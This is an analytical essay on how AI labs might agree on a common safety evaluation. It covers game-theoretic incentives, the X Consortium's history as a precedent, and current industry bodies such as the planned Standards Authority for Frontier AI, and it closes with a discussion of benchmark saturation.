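Lowering a lab's payoff by some amount k when it uses a private test can reverse this. If its rival keeps the common test, a lab then gets 3 for staying and 4 − k for leaving. If its rival has left, it gets 1 for staying and 2 − k for leaving. When k is greater than 1, staying is better in both cases, so each lab keeps the common test whatever it expects the other to do. With k = 1.5, for instance, leaving brings 2.5 instead of 3, or 0.5 instead of 1. A reduction of less than 1 makes leaving less attractive but does not change either lab's choice.

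Large customers could press labs to adopt a common test. Farrell and Simcoe's 2011 chapter gives the example of Wal-Mart, which helped to standardise radio identification tags by committing to one specification. Film studios likewise helped to settle the contest between the Blu-ray and HD-DVD disc formats. A bank or government department that refused to buy a model without a result from the common test would influence labs in the same way. An insurer could charge more to cover a model that had been tested only privately.

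A law could also lead labs to adopt a common standard. According to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), three US states have passed statutes on safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they manage severe risks. But a law would lead labs to a common standard only if the consequences for a lab depended on which test it used. If the law only requires a lab to publish some test result, the lab can choose a lenient test.

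Repeated interaction might keep labs on a common test even if no outsider penalizes leaving. Labs release new models several times a year, so each could use the common test until the other leaves and then abandon it for good. If both stay, each gets 3 per round. A lab that leaves first gets 4 in that round and 2 in every later one. If δ is the probability that another round follows, staying is worth 3/(1 − δ) and leaving is worth 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ), so staying is better when δ is above one half. This works only if each lab can tell when the other has left, which is difficult because changing the number of attempts or the token budget can turn a strict test into a lenient one.

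People do seem to reciprocate in this way when they can see each other's moves. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants played competing developers. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which repeats the game with language models, describes the rules. In each round, a company chooses Safe, which costs money and moves it forward one step, or Unsafe, which moves it one and a half steps but makes it more likely to lose everything at the end. The race lasts at least five rounds, then has a one in five chance of ending after each round, and lasts nine on average. The company in front at the end wins a prize.

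The participants based their choices partly on their opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe. An idealised game differs greatly from a company's decision to release a model, but the result suggests that developers who are trying to catch up would pose the greatest risk to a common test.

A developer that never joins poses a similar problem. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, advised President Trump against an industry standards body. If Meta used its own lenient test while the members kept the strict one, it would be in the position of the lab that gets 4.

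### Choosing a lenient tester

A lab that wants an easier test can still have an outsider run it, by choosing a sympathetic one. Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping*, analysed this choice for companies seeking an endorsement for their technology. In their model, the company first picks a certifier, knowing that some are more sympathetic than others. The certifier then examines the technology and decides whether to endorse it, perhaps after demanding changes. Finally, users decide whether to adopt it. A tougher certifier is less likely to approve the technology, but its approval persuades more users.

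Suppose customers think a new AI model has a 70 per cent chance of being safe, and will buy it only if they are at least 80 per cent sure. The lab can choose among three testers that all pass every safe model but differ in how many dangerous models they let through.

| Share of dangerous models that the tester passes | Chance that the lab's model passes | Customers' confidence after a pass |
|---|---|---|
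| 10% | 73% | 96% |
| 50% | 85% | 82% |
| 90% | 97% | 72% |

The lab will choose the tester that passes half of the dangerous models. The strictest tester gives customers more confidence than the lab needs, and the laxest one gives them too little. If customers insisted on 95 per cent confidence, the lab would have to use the strictest tester. But if they trusted the lab more and started out 79 per cent confident that its model was safe, a pass from the laxest tester would raise their confidence to 81 per cent, which would be enough. Lerner and Tirole conclude more generally that the more attractive a technology already is, the friendlier the certifier its owner can use and the fewer concessions the owner has to make.

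Real standards bodies provide some evidence for this. *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, by Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, found that bodies oriented towards technology owners demanded fewer concessions from them, and that better standards tended to go to bodies friendlier to owners. These findings are correlations, and they concern technical standards, whose users soon find out for themselves whether a product works.

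Customers of an AI lab have less chance to learn how many dangerous models a tester lets through, and may never find out, so they can't always discount a pass from a lenient tester. They also may not want a strict test, because a company that buys a coding assistant bears very little of the risk that somebody else will use the same model to make a pathogen.

Labs have said little about who would choose the testers. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed OpenAI's proposal for federal rules and found that it described the overriding of state laws in far more detail than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors. A single standards body would at least limit labs' choice of testers. According to The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all want one body to set standards and certify compliance.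 However, if labs set up the body themselves, they could make it a certifier that favors them.

### Differences that nobody wants

Labs sometimes use different tests for reasons other than gaining an advantage. Simcoe and Watson distinguish three causes of incompatibility, using familiar words in a narrower sense than usual. In their terms, forking occurs when at least one company wants to be incompatible. Fragmentation occurs when all the companies want a common standard but each prefers its own technology. Splintering occurs when variety builds up because many companies choose independently.

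The testers have splintered by running slightly different subsets of the SWE-bench Verified problems. None of them benefits from the difference, but none can make the results comparable by changing its own list alone. American railways had the same trouble in the 1860s, when they used at least 23 different track widths. The last big difference, between North and South, ended in May and June 1886, when an association of southern railways arranged for its members to convert about 13,000 miles of track. Companies deep in the South had little to gain and were reluctant, but they converted because the association convinced them that all their neighbours would. A steward for AI tests could settle the list of problems in much the same way, and much more cheaply.

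A company that wants to be incompatible is harder to bring into a common standard. AOL had the largest instant messaging service of the late 1990s and blocked competitors' early attempts to connect to it without permission, because it did not want to share the advantage of its size. In 2001, American regulators approved AOL's merger with Time Warner on the condition that it open its user directory to rivals before it offered more advanced messaging services. The services reached agreements with each other over the next few years.

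Simcoe and Watson suggest that such a company can be recognised because it changes its preferred technology whenever a rival tries to become compatible. An AI lab that did badly on a common test might similarly drop or alter a test each time its competitors began to report it. A single change would prove little, since labs also have to replace tests that have become saturated.

### What labs gain from comparable results

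The evaluation game may be too pessimistic a model. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that competition does not always reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome. Comparable evaluations might also benefit labs by lowering costs, increasing credibility and protecting them from a reckless competitor.

Suppose each lab gets an extra benefit g when both use the common test, so each receives 3 + g. If g is greater than 1, a lab whose rival stays will want to stay. But if the rival leaves, leaving is still better, because it brings 2 instead of 1. The game now has two stable outcomes, one in which both labs keep the common test and one in which neither does. A lab will keep the test only if it trusts the other to do so, whereas an outside penalty k above 1 for leaving would keep both labs on the test without that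 trust.

Sharing costs is a plausible reason to adopt a common standard, since labs could divide the expense of writing test items and building a harness. They have shown some interest. Tech Newsday's *Google, Microsoft form group to create best practices for emerging AI models* (2023) reports that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic founded the Frontier Model Forum partly to advance technical evaluations and benchmarks. Three years later, however, Ulurmak and Kurban found no shared evaluation protocol in common use. The savings may also be small for a lab that runs the shared harness alongside its own. Labs can also share costs without a common safety test, as they do in the Agentic AI Foundation, which looks after shared software for AI agents.

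Credibility has more evidence behind it, most of it indirect. Farrell and Simcoe's 2011 chapter cites a study of patents that companies had disclosed to standards bodies, which found that later patents cited a technology more often after a body had endorsed it. An endorsement can therefore affect what other companies do, even when it isn't binding. OpenAI and Anthropic accepted some risk to their reputations when they let each other test their models in 2025. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI publicly praised a proposal for regulation from his competitor Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in July 2026.

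A lab gives up very little by praising a proposal, and outsiders may not trust a body that the labs run themselves. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bill Gates called self-regulation insufficient for AI in the same month news of the plan came out.

The labs probably value a common standard most for protecting them from a rival's recklessness. A serious accident at one lab could bring public anger and new restrictions on all of them. Their leaders' calls for restraint fit this concern. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, and Altman told the United Nations Security Council in September 2026 that OpenAI would slow down. The race experiment also suggests that players are more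 willing to be careful when their opponents are.

This benefit explains why a lab would want a common test to exist, but not why it would keep to the test. A lab gets the protection whenever its rival uses the strict test, whichever test it uses itself. The evaluation game's payoffs already include this protection, since a lab gets 4 or 3 if its rival stays and only 2 or 1 if its rival leaves. The record of voluntary promises gives some reason to doubt that labs would keep to a common test. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says that developers have backslid on safety commitments over the past year and have allegedly reinterpreted their own requirements. ARI campaigns for mandatory rules and so has an interest in saying this, but the game predicts the same behaviour when leaving carries no penalty.

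The three labs seem to recognise the problem, since they have modelled their Standards Authority on FINRA, which sets and enforces rules for American brokers. Stan reports that, as of late September, they had not said what enforcement powers the Authority would have. Until they do, nobody can judge whether a member would lose more than it gained by leaving.

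## Who hosts, pays and decides

Computer makers could leave the X Consortium at any time, so MIT had to run X in a way that rival makers would keep accepting. MIT employed the people who made the decisions and, formally at least, gave members a say but not control. That arrangement lasted six years. The independent company that took over in 1994 answered more directly to the members and closed after three years. AI developers have since set up two joint bodies and planned a third, but only the Agentic AI Foundation has a host like MIT.

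### The director, the members and the dues

Bob Scheifler, as director, made the final decisions on the design of X. According to the consortium's 1991 manual page, *XConsortium*, an MIT steering committee oversaw the consortium and helped set policy. Members' representatives sat on a separate advisory committee, which met regularly to review plans and suggest new ones. A computer maker could press for a feature there but could not order MIT to add it.

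Members also voted on standards, according to Packard, who worked on the consortium's staff. The manual page mentions a formal technical review of each finished specification but no required majority. The vote may have mattered less than the design work before it. A small team of engineers from several companies typically led each design while others followed and reviewed it, mostly by email, so a company could raise objections long before the formal review.

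In 1991 the staff was Scheifler and six others, all full-time employees of the Laboratory for Computer Science. Ralph Swick, a DEC employee, worked alongside them. A staff this small could maintain the sample implementation but could not also tune it for every manufacturer's machines. Tech Monitor reported in 1993 that many innovations in X had come from member companies, which took the sample code and refined it for sale.

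The members still relied on the staff for their shared code. Andrew Updegrove, the consortium's lawyer from 1993, recalled in *Celebrating 30 Years of the X Windows System* (2014) that Scheifler told him, "The members think of us as their outsourced development shop."

Membership dues funded the consortium, which charged no licence fees for X. Large organisations joined as members and smaller ones as affiliates. Around the time of the founding, Tech Monitor put the affiliate fee at $15,000. The 1991 manual page lists 41 members and 54 affiliates. If every affiliate paid $15,000 a year, they contributed about $810,000, not counting members' dues. MIT's next industry consortium, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), charged full members $150,000 for the three years from October 1994 and required any company with annual sales above $50 million to join at that level.

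The consortium's 1991 list of members and affiliates included computer buyers, such as the chemical company DuPont, and both sides of the dispute over Unix. AT&T's Unix subsidiary was a member, and the Open Software Foundation, which AT&T's opponents had created, was an affiliate.

### Why Sun hesitated

X threatened Sun more than it threatened most other members, because Sun's older window system, SunView, dominated Unix workstations and already had commercial applications. According to Packard, Jim Gettys and Smokey Wallace persuaded DEC's management to have X11 written and released on liberal terms to displace SunView and "reset the market". MIT had no workstation to sell, but DEC, one of its largest contributors, had a commercial reason to give the code away.

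Sun also had a newer system, NeWS, by James Gosling and David Rosenthal. A NeWS client could send the server small programs to run, written in PostScript, a language for describing pages, whereas an X client can only send requests from a fixed list. Packard remembered NeWS as "very slow, but pretty cool". Tech Monitor attributed Sun's initial reluctance to get involved with X to its preference for NeWS.

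Sun joined anyway, as a founding member. It gave up very little, because the consortium had authority over X but not over its members' other products. Sun later built a server that combined X11 with NeWS and kept the source code closed.

An AI lab could join a consortium on similar terms. It could keep its private evaluation, much as Sun kept NeWS, if it also ran the shared one and reported the result.

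### The move out of MIT

MIT and the members decided in 1992 to make the consortium independent. In late 1993, Scheifler told the news service Newsbytes that the consortium had outgrown the university and wanted closer ties to industry, according to Tech Monitor. He called the academic setting an experiment. A separate company could pay industry salaries to attract good staff and put more effort into communicating with the outside world. According to an earlier Tech Monitor report, the consortium also lacked coordinated marketing and a long-term view of what belonged in X. Both weaknesses were becoming more serious as Microsoft Windows spread.

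The two reports differ on who would lead the new company. The earlier one named Luther Abel, a graphics developer who had worked at DEC and Data General, and said Scheifler would return to research at MIT on subjects other than X. That plan evidently changed, since the later report calls Scheifler the director of the new company, and the company's own account, *XConsortium*, lists him as president when the company closed. He therefore led the consortium both before and after the move.

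The members' formal role changed much more than the leadership did. At MIT, the members' representatives had only advised. Now the members elected a board of directors every year, and the board approved the planned work, set the dues and appointed the president.

The big vendors did not take over the board. None of its last eight directors came from DEC, IBM or Sun. Four came from member companies (Hewlett-Packard, Silicon Graphics, NetManage and Tech-Source), three came from firms not on the final membership list, and the eighth was Scheifler.

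### Motif, the Common Desktop Environment and closure

In 1995 the company became the prime contractor for the next versions of Motif, the interface that Hewlett-Packard and DEC had backed against Sun's Open Look, and of the Common Desktop Environment (CDE), a Unix desktop that used Motif. At MIT the consortium had mostly provided mechanism and left policy to others, but now it was building a particular look for the screen under a contract with its own sponsors.

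Anyone could use X without paying, but the new products came with different terms. LINFO describes CDE as proprietary. Motif carried a fee on every copy, according to *Whither the X Window System?*, a 1999 article by the DEC engineer Finnbarr Murphy. He writes that the fee was too high for companies that sold Linux to include Motif in their basic product.

The contract came to occupy most of the engineers. The staff list in *XConsortium* has twelve people working on CDE and four on X itself, excluding former employees, whom it marks as "emeritus". Over the same period, the membership shrank from 95 organisations in 1991 to just over 60 in the final list, and the number of full members fell from 41 to 19. The company had added new classes of membership, which accounts for a little of the fall in full members, but Apple, AT&T's Unix subsidiary and Xerox were no longer members of any kind.

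On 1 July 1996 the X Consortium announced that it would hand X over to The Open Group, recently formed by merging the Open Software Foundation with another standards group. Scheifler said in the X Consortium's press release (1996) that X was mature enough to do without a dedicated consortium. The engineers would first finish the Motif and CDE contract and one more release of X, which let X programs appear inside web pages. The company left open whether it would continue in a reduced form, but it closed on 31 December 1996.

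Scheifler's explanation is plausible, since X had kept the same core protocol for nine years. The lists suggest that money may have mattered too, though Scheifler did not give this as a reason. Fewer large companies were paying dues, and the contract that employed most of the engineers was about to end.

The Open Group ran its own X project for only about eighteen months. According to Murphy, it ended the project in mid-1998, and several of the companies involved then formed X.Org. X.Org had three levels of membership. Members who paid for the highest level got a seat on the executive board and direct access to the contractor who fixed bugs, and members at higher levels received new releases earlier.

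### Two insiders' verdicts

Packard blames the consortium's problems on its funding. He argues that its corporate sponsors were committed to closed software and that "pay for say turns out to have powerful control". As a result, he says, nobody could change the core protocol, and people outside the membership were pushed out of the collaboration.

Packard's main example is XFree86, a group that adapted X to ordinary personal computers and gave the result away. In *Sustaining X Development*, he calls the group "the rebel alliance" and describes it as locked out of the consortium's process. The exclusion cannot have been complete, because the consortium's final list of affiliates includes the XFree86 Project. But only organisations could join, so individual volunteers could not. XFree86 was bringing X to cheap PCs just as those machines were displacing the members' workstations.

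Packard's slides include no case in which the members overruled Scheifler. He also favours software licences that require everyone to share their changes, which the members did not want. His evidence is stronger on who was missing from the discussions than on what the sponsors forced MIT to do.

Updegrove is much warmer. He credits Scheifler with building a community of developers across many companies years before Linus Torvalds did the same for Linux, the free operating system. He recalls that at the meeting where the consortium decided to close, somebody suggested offering to support Linux, which they were just starting to hear about, but the consortium never made the offer. He thinks it could have filled the role now held by the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after Linux and many other shared software projects.

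Updegrove doesn't regret this. If a group of large vendors had adopted Linux that early, he argues, Microsoft and others would have recognised the threat and tried to kill it. Nobody can test that claim, and his memory for dates is imperfect. He writes that MIT already hosted W3C when vendors wanted a similar structure in 1987, but *LCS announces Web industry consortium*, from MIT News, reported the launch of W3C in October 1994. By then the laboratory's director was citing X as evidence of what MIT could do for the web. Still, Updegrove attended the final meeting, and his story points to a real weakness, which is that the consortium had only one main product and a temporary contract, so it had little left to do once its members considered the product finished.

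An evaluation body that depended on a single test could end the same way much sooner. X stayed useful for decades, while the leading models may saturate a test within a year or two. The body would need a continuing job, such as replacing old tests.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is the oldest of the AI counterparts. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It is an independent non-profit with its own staff. The member companies fund it, and their representatives sit on its board. Compared with the X Consortium, the advisory committee has taken the place of the steering committee, and no host institution fills MIT's role.

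The Forum publishes guidance on safety practices, supports research and gives its members a way to share information about threats and weaknesses in their models. These services are useful, but they don't make the Forum a steward, because a lab can disregard its advice on testing and still produce a result as official as any other lab's.

Three of the founders evidently want something stronger. According to 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of reporting by The Information, the planned Standards Authority would have more power to implement standards and could take part in testing directly. The account also cites a person who had worked with the Forum and doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new body.

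### The Agentic AI Foundation

The Linux Foundation set up the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025 to look after software that helps AI agents work with other programs. Anthropic contributed the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect a model to outside tools and data. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for the instructions a software project gives coding agents. The payments company Block contributed an agent called goose. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also joined.

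Its members pay dues, and a governing board decides how to spend the money and which projects to accept. Each project's maintainers keep control of its technical direction. This resembles the division at MIT, where companies supplied the money and Scheifler decided what counted as X. The host also has no model of its own to sell, so Anthropic's competitors can build on the Model Context Protocol with less fear that Anthropic will change it to suit itself.

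The incentives also resemble those behind X. Each tool that works with the protocol makes every compatible agent more useful, so a lab gains customers by sharing the protocol. The Foundation shows that rival labs will hand over valuable technology to a neutral host when sharing helps them sell their products. A test that might delay a product is much harder to share, and the Foundation has no role in safety evaluation.

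### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The Standards Authority began as a plan for a *self-regulatory organisation*, an industry body that sets and enforces rules for its own members. Thomas (2026) proposed in April that AI developers form one under federal supervision. Google adopted the idea in June under the name FARO, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published his own version on 14 July. All three took FINRA as their model. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, describe FINRA as an industry-funded body that oversees brokers under the supervision of the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

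For a while the American government seemed likely to provide the supervision. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported in July on a proposal from the administration. 李 reports that the White House drafted an executive order, but the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

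The three labs went ahead on their own. OpenAI confirmed in mid-September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the body would have no government oversight. That leaves out an essential part of the FINRA model, the SEC oversight that gives FINRA its authority and keeps the industry in check.

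#### What it would do

The Authority would support testing by outside organisations before a model's release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and set qualifications for independent auditors. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) adds that the Authority would turn the labs' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices. This could be its most useful job if the practices specify the harness and the number of attempts. The standards would be voluntary, according to 信報's *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構* (2026).

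The labs had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this work. 李 reports that some members of the labs' working group doubted that CAISI had enough resources and wanted to add to its tests. They had not settled how the two bodies would divide the work, so a lab might have to take two similar tests, or a danger might go untested because each body expected the other to cover it.

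OpenAI supports another effort, Appia, which plans to write open specifications that turn international standards into practical criteria for assessing AI. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* presents this as a way for outside assessors to produce evidence that others can reuse. Appia and the Authority could complement each other if one wrote general criteria and the other wrote detailed tests for the most capable models. If both wrote criteria for the same models, the field would have two stewards, and a lab could choose between them.

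#### Who would belong

In late September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only certain members, and they had not settled the rules for admitting others. The Authority would decide which models count as "frontier" and therefore need evaluation. According to 李, the working group expects to leave Meta and many developers of open models out of the first round, though it could include them later if their models become capable enough.

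A developer left out at the start would escape some testing, but it might also have no voice in writing tests it later has to take. Some people in the industry fear the Authority will become a barrier to entry, especially for open-model developers. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The Straits Times quotes him asking who writes the rules and "who gets to participate". Gomez competes with these labs, so he has an interest in the answer, but Packard made much the same complaint about X.

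金融界 reports that the labs approached Sriram Krishnan about becoming chief executive. He advised the White House on AI until June 2026 and was earlier a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. 李 also names Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden, as under discussion for leading posts. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The working group had not yet formally approached everyone on the list.

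Several of these people know a lot about AI testing or government. But Christiano, for example, would have to separate his work for the Authority from his duties at a foundation tied to one of the Authority's founders. Scheifler's position was easier because his employer did not compete with any member.

In late September 2026, the Authority was still a plan. According to Stan, the labs hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. Reports of the plan did not specify any dues or voting rules.

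### Neutral between rivals, or independent of them all

| | X Consortium | Frontier Model Forum | Agentic AI Foundation | Standards Authority (plan of September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Host** | MIT until the end of 1993, then its own company | None; an independent non-profit | Linux Foundation | None announced |
| **Money** | Dues, plus contract work from 1995 | Member companies | Dues | Mostly industry, in Hassabis's proposal |
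| **Votes** | Members voted on standards and later elected the board; at MIT the director had final technical authority | Members' representatives sit on the board | Board controls money and admits projects; maintainers make technical decisions | No rules reported |
| **Scope** | X standards and sample code, later also Motif and CDE | Safety guidance, research and sharing of information | Protocols and software for AI agents | Standards for testing, incident reports and auditors |
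| **Who is outside** | Individual volunteers and companies that did not join | AI developers that are not members | Companies that do not join have no vote on the board but can use the software | At first, Meta and many open-model developers |

Only the Agentic AI Foundation has a host that resembles MIT, and MIT itself was never independent of vendors. LINFO describes Project Athena, which gave rise to X, as a joint effort with DEC. According to Packard, engineers at a DEC laboratory wrote most of the sample implementation of X11. Members' dues then paid the consortium's staff.

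MIT could still be neutral because it did not care whose workstations sold best. MIT and the members all wanted X to succeed, and its success put nobody at risk. A safety test also has to protect people outside the industry. A host could treat Google, OpenAI and Anthropic equally and still let all three use a test that is too easy. The Linux Foundation, which gets much of its money from technology companies, might treat each lab fairly without being independent of them as a group.

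CAISI comes closer on money, because taxpayers fund it and it sells no models. But it belongs to an administration that wants American AI companies to lead the world, and its priorities can change with an election. A university would be further from politics, though many take research money from AI companies. It would also face the problem that Scheifler gave as a reason for leaving MIT, since AI labs pay far more than a university can.

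The number of payers matters as well as the host. If its 41 full members in 1991 paid equal dues, the X Consortium would have lost at most 2.4 per cent of its income when one left. If three labs funded the Standards Authority equally, it would lose a third of its funding when one left, so a lab could influence the Authority without a formal veto.

Testing would make the dependence worse because it is expensive. Hassabis wrote that funding would have to be "substantial" to pay for skilled staff and large-scale computing. Writing procedures and maintaining a shared harness would cost much less. If the Authority did only that and left the tests to CAISI or independent testers, modest dues from many members might be enough. A low fee for smaller organisations, like the $15,000 that MIT charged its affiliates, could also bring in universities and open-model developers. They would need votes as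 well, because otherwise three members could still make the Authority's decisions, however many others joined.

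## How a standard is revised

Members of a standards body need their votes most when somebody wants to change the standard. The X Consortium's set procedure for changes was slow, but this did little harm because the core of X seldom had to change. AI evaluations can stop being useful within a year, so a consortium of labs would have to replace parts of its standard much more often than MIT did.

### From proposal to standard

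According to the MIT X Consortium's 1991 manual page, a design team could submit its completed specification for formal technical review. The procedure also included a public review, in which people outside the consortium could comment, and a "proof of concept". The proof was usually a portable public implementation, though the consortium could accept other methods in particular cases.

The designers of X11 had learned from experience to value a working implementation. Gettys and colleagues wrote that they were very sceptical of systems that were widely adopted before anyone had implemented them. Their own early design supported input devices such as trackballs and tablets. While building and testing it, they realised they understood the problem less well than they had thought, and removed this support. It came back as an extension, which became a full standard in September 1991, according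 to the notes for *X Window System, Version 11, Release 5*.

PEX, the extension for three-dimensional graphics, went through the whole procedure. It let a program on one machine send drawing commands from PHIGS, an international 3D graphics standard, to a screen on another. DEC and Sun proposed it at an MIT-sponsored meeting in June 1987, seven months before the consortium opened. A team from Apollo, DEC, Hewlett-Packard and Sun revised the proposal, held three public reviews and released the finished specification in December 1987.

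The proof of concept took much longer. A year later, Scheifler (1988) announced in *Public PEX Implementation Underway* that thirteen sponsors, most of them computer makers, would pay for a public implementation. Sun won the contract, and the sponsors sent representatives to review its design. Public release of the code was planned for late autumn 1990. But in January 1991, Scheifler still listed PEX as a draft and warned that the specification might change incompatibly if programmers found serious problems.

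The code came out with Release 5 in September 1991. It supported only 8-bit colour and could not yet draw transparent objects or hide surfaces that lay behind others. In November 1992, *Release of Final PEXlib Document* (Stevenson, 1992) announced the final specification for PEXlib, the library through which programs called PEX. That was almost five and a half years after DEC and Sun made their proposal. The companies had agreed on the first specification in only six months.

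Packard later counted PEX among the consortium's "absolute failures", in Corbet's words. The consortium's 1994 notes for *X Window System, Version 11, Release 6* were more favourable, stating that most if not all major vendors distributed PEX. Both accounts may be right, since vendors can ship a feature that few programs use. *The (Re)Architecture of the X Window System* (Gettys and Packard, 2004) gives support for OpenGL, a different 3D system, as an example of a significant extension to X.

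A small extension could move faster. Packard (1989), *X Nonrectangular Window Shape Extension Protocol*, specified non-rectangular windows, which programmers wanted for things like buttons with rounded corners. It added nine requests and one new kind of event, and the consortium had approved it by November 1990. It was still at version 1.0 in Release 6.4, several years later.

### Why X is still at version 11

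Before using an extension, a client queries the server for it by name. If the server has the extension, it returns a number, which the client puts at the start of every request for that extension. A second number identifies the operation, such as changing a window's outline. If the server lacks the extension, its reply shows this before the client sends any such request, so the client can work without it. The protocol reserves 128 numbers for extensions, and each extension can have many operations.

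The consortium could add features without changing the core protocol. MIT published Release 1 of X11 on 15 September 1987. It had reached Release 4 by November 1990 and published Release 5 in September 1991. The independent company that succeeded the consortium published Release 6 in May 1994. Each release was a new edition of the code and documents, but all used version 11 of the protocol. With a few stated exceptions, programs written for Release 5 also worked with the libraries and servers of Release 6.

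Extensions could even overcome limits in the core protocol. Every X request includes its length as a 16-bit count of four-byte units, which limits a request to 65,535 × 4 bytes, or about 262,000 bytes. Release 6 added an extension that allowed larger requests, and older programs could ignore it.

The consortium could not remove mistakes as easily as it could add features. X11's rules for wide curved lines produce lumpy curves, but the designers noticed only when programmers were writing a test suite, too late to amend the specification. In 2009, Packard complained about a complicated way for programs to take control of the keyboard and mouse. No application still used it and it was getting in the way of better features, but removing it would have broken the protocol.

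Gettys and his co-authors also worried in 1990 that programmers might avoid extensions altogether, because too many users would have old servers that lacked them. Optional parts of an AI evaluation have the same weakness. If a consortium adds an optional test and only two members run it, readers can compare only those two on that test.

X now changes so little that its developers manage without the old procedure. When someone asked in August 2024 how they approved protocol changes, Alan Coopersmith of Oracle replied, "I don't think we have a formal process these days" (Coopersmith, 2024, in *X11 Specification process*).

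### Open Look against Motif

X's core could stay stable partly because it left out the subjects vendors disagreed on most. The protocol covers operations such as drawing a line or reporting a mouse click, but it doesn't define buttons or menus. Programmers get those from a *toolkit*, a library of ready-made interface elements. The consortium standardised the Intrinsics, a common base for building toolkits, and left the appearance and behaviour of the elements to others.

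Vendors could agree on X and still disagree over toolkits. Sun and AT&T backed Open Look, while the Open Software Foundation backed Motif. X/Open, a standards group with members from both camps, tried to choose between the two toolkits. Tech Monitor reported that it reached agreement on X11 and everything up to the Intrinsics, but no further. A single programming interface for both toolkits was proving too difficult to develop, and neither camp would accept a compromise that looked like the other's product. Open Look's supporters repeatedly proposed compromises, but the Open Software Foundation rejected them, according to another Tech Monitor report.

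The stand-off hurt the companies that wrote applications. Jim Gettys complained in a talk in 2000 that they could not rely on a customer's machine having either toolkit (USENIX's *The Motif vs. Open Look War*). He said most applications ended up using the "ugly" Athena widgets, a basic toolkit that came free with MIT's code. The consortium had never made these widgets a standard, and it acknowledged in its Release 6 notes that they were a low priority.

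The consortium's *Inter-Client Communication Conventions Manual* dealt with part of the problem by setting rules for how programs exchanged copied text, shared colours and cooperated with whichever window manager the user had chosen. Version 2.0, which came with Release 6 in 1994, clarified many of these rules and gave programs a way to check which version a window manager followed. A Motif program and an Open Look program could then work side by side on one screen, but they still looked different, and programmers had to choose between Motif and Open Look.

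The contest ended when Sun adopted Motif. The Motif-based CDE then gave commercial Unix machines a common look. But Gettys called CDE a political compromise that had damaged the technology and caused further delay, and said all toolkit innovation had stopped (USENIX's *Final War*). The Open Group put Motif and CDE into its Unix 98 Workstation standard, but later Unix standards dropped the graphical parts, according to a mailing-list discussion, *ANSI (C) vs IEEE (POSIX) Standards Body Selection*.

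A similar fight among AI labs over thresholds would do less harm than the toolkit war did, because readers who reject a lab's threshold can still use its test results. A counterpart to the conventions manual would still help. It could require each developer to state which test, how many attempts and what score would lead it to add safeguards, but let each developer choose the score.

### How evaluations wear out

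A specification for drawing rectangles is as good after ten years as when it was new, but a test of an AI model loses value as models improve, as its items spread online and as models learn to recognise tests.

Saturation is obvious when every model scores 99 per cent, but a test can stop separating the best models well before that. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation in 60 text-based benchmarks (tests with a fixed set of items). They compared the gap between the best model and the fifth-best with the uncertainty in that gap:

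R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = e^(−R²)

where s₁ and s₅ are the two models' scores and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the error. Suppose the best model solves 90 per cent of a 400-item test and the fifth-best solves 86 per cent. By Akhtar and colleagues' method, the standard error is about 10 percentage points, so R is 0.39 and the index is 0.86. They call anything from 0.7 upwards highly saturated, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks were in that range. So were 43 per cent of the benchmarks less than two years old.

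These counts depend heavily on how they estimated the error. To keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results, they replaced the number of items with its square root, which treats a 400-item test as if it had only 20. With all 400 items, the standard error in the example falls to 2.3 points and the index to 0.05, which they would call low. When they used the full number of items on their real data, fewer than one in five benchmarks stayed in the same category, but the order from most to least saturated changed little. Their ranking is therefore more reliable than their finding that nearly half the benchmarks are saturated.

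Benchmarks with more items tended to be less saturated, partly because extra items reduce the error in the formula. Benchmarks written by experts also held up better than others of similar age. Keeping the items secret made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had secret items.

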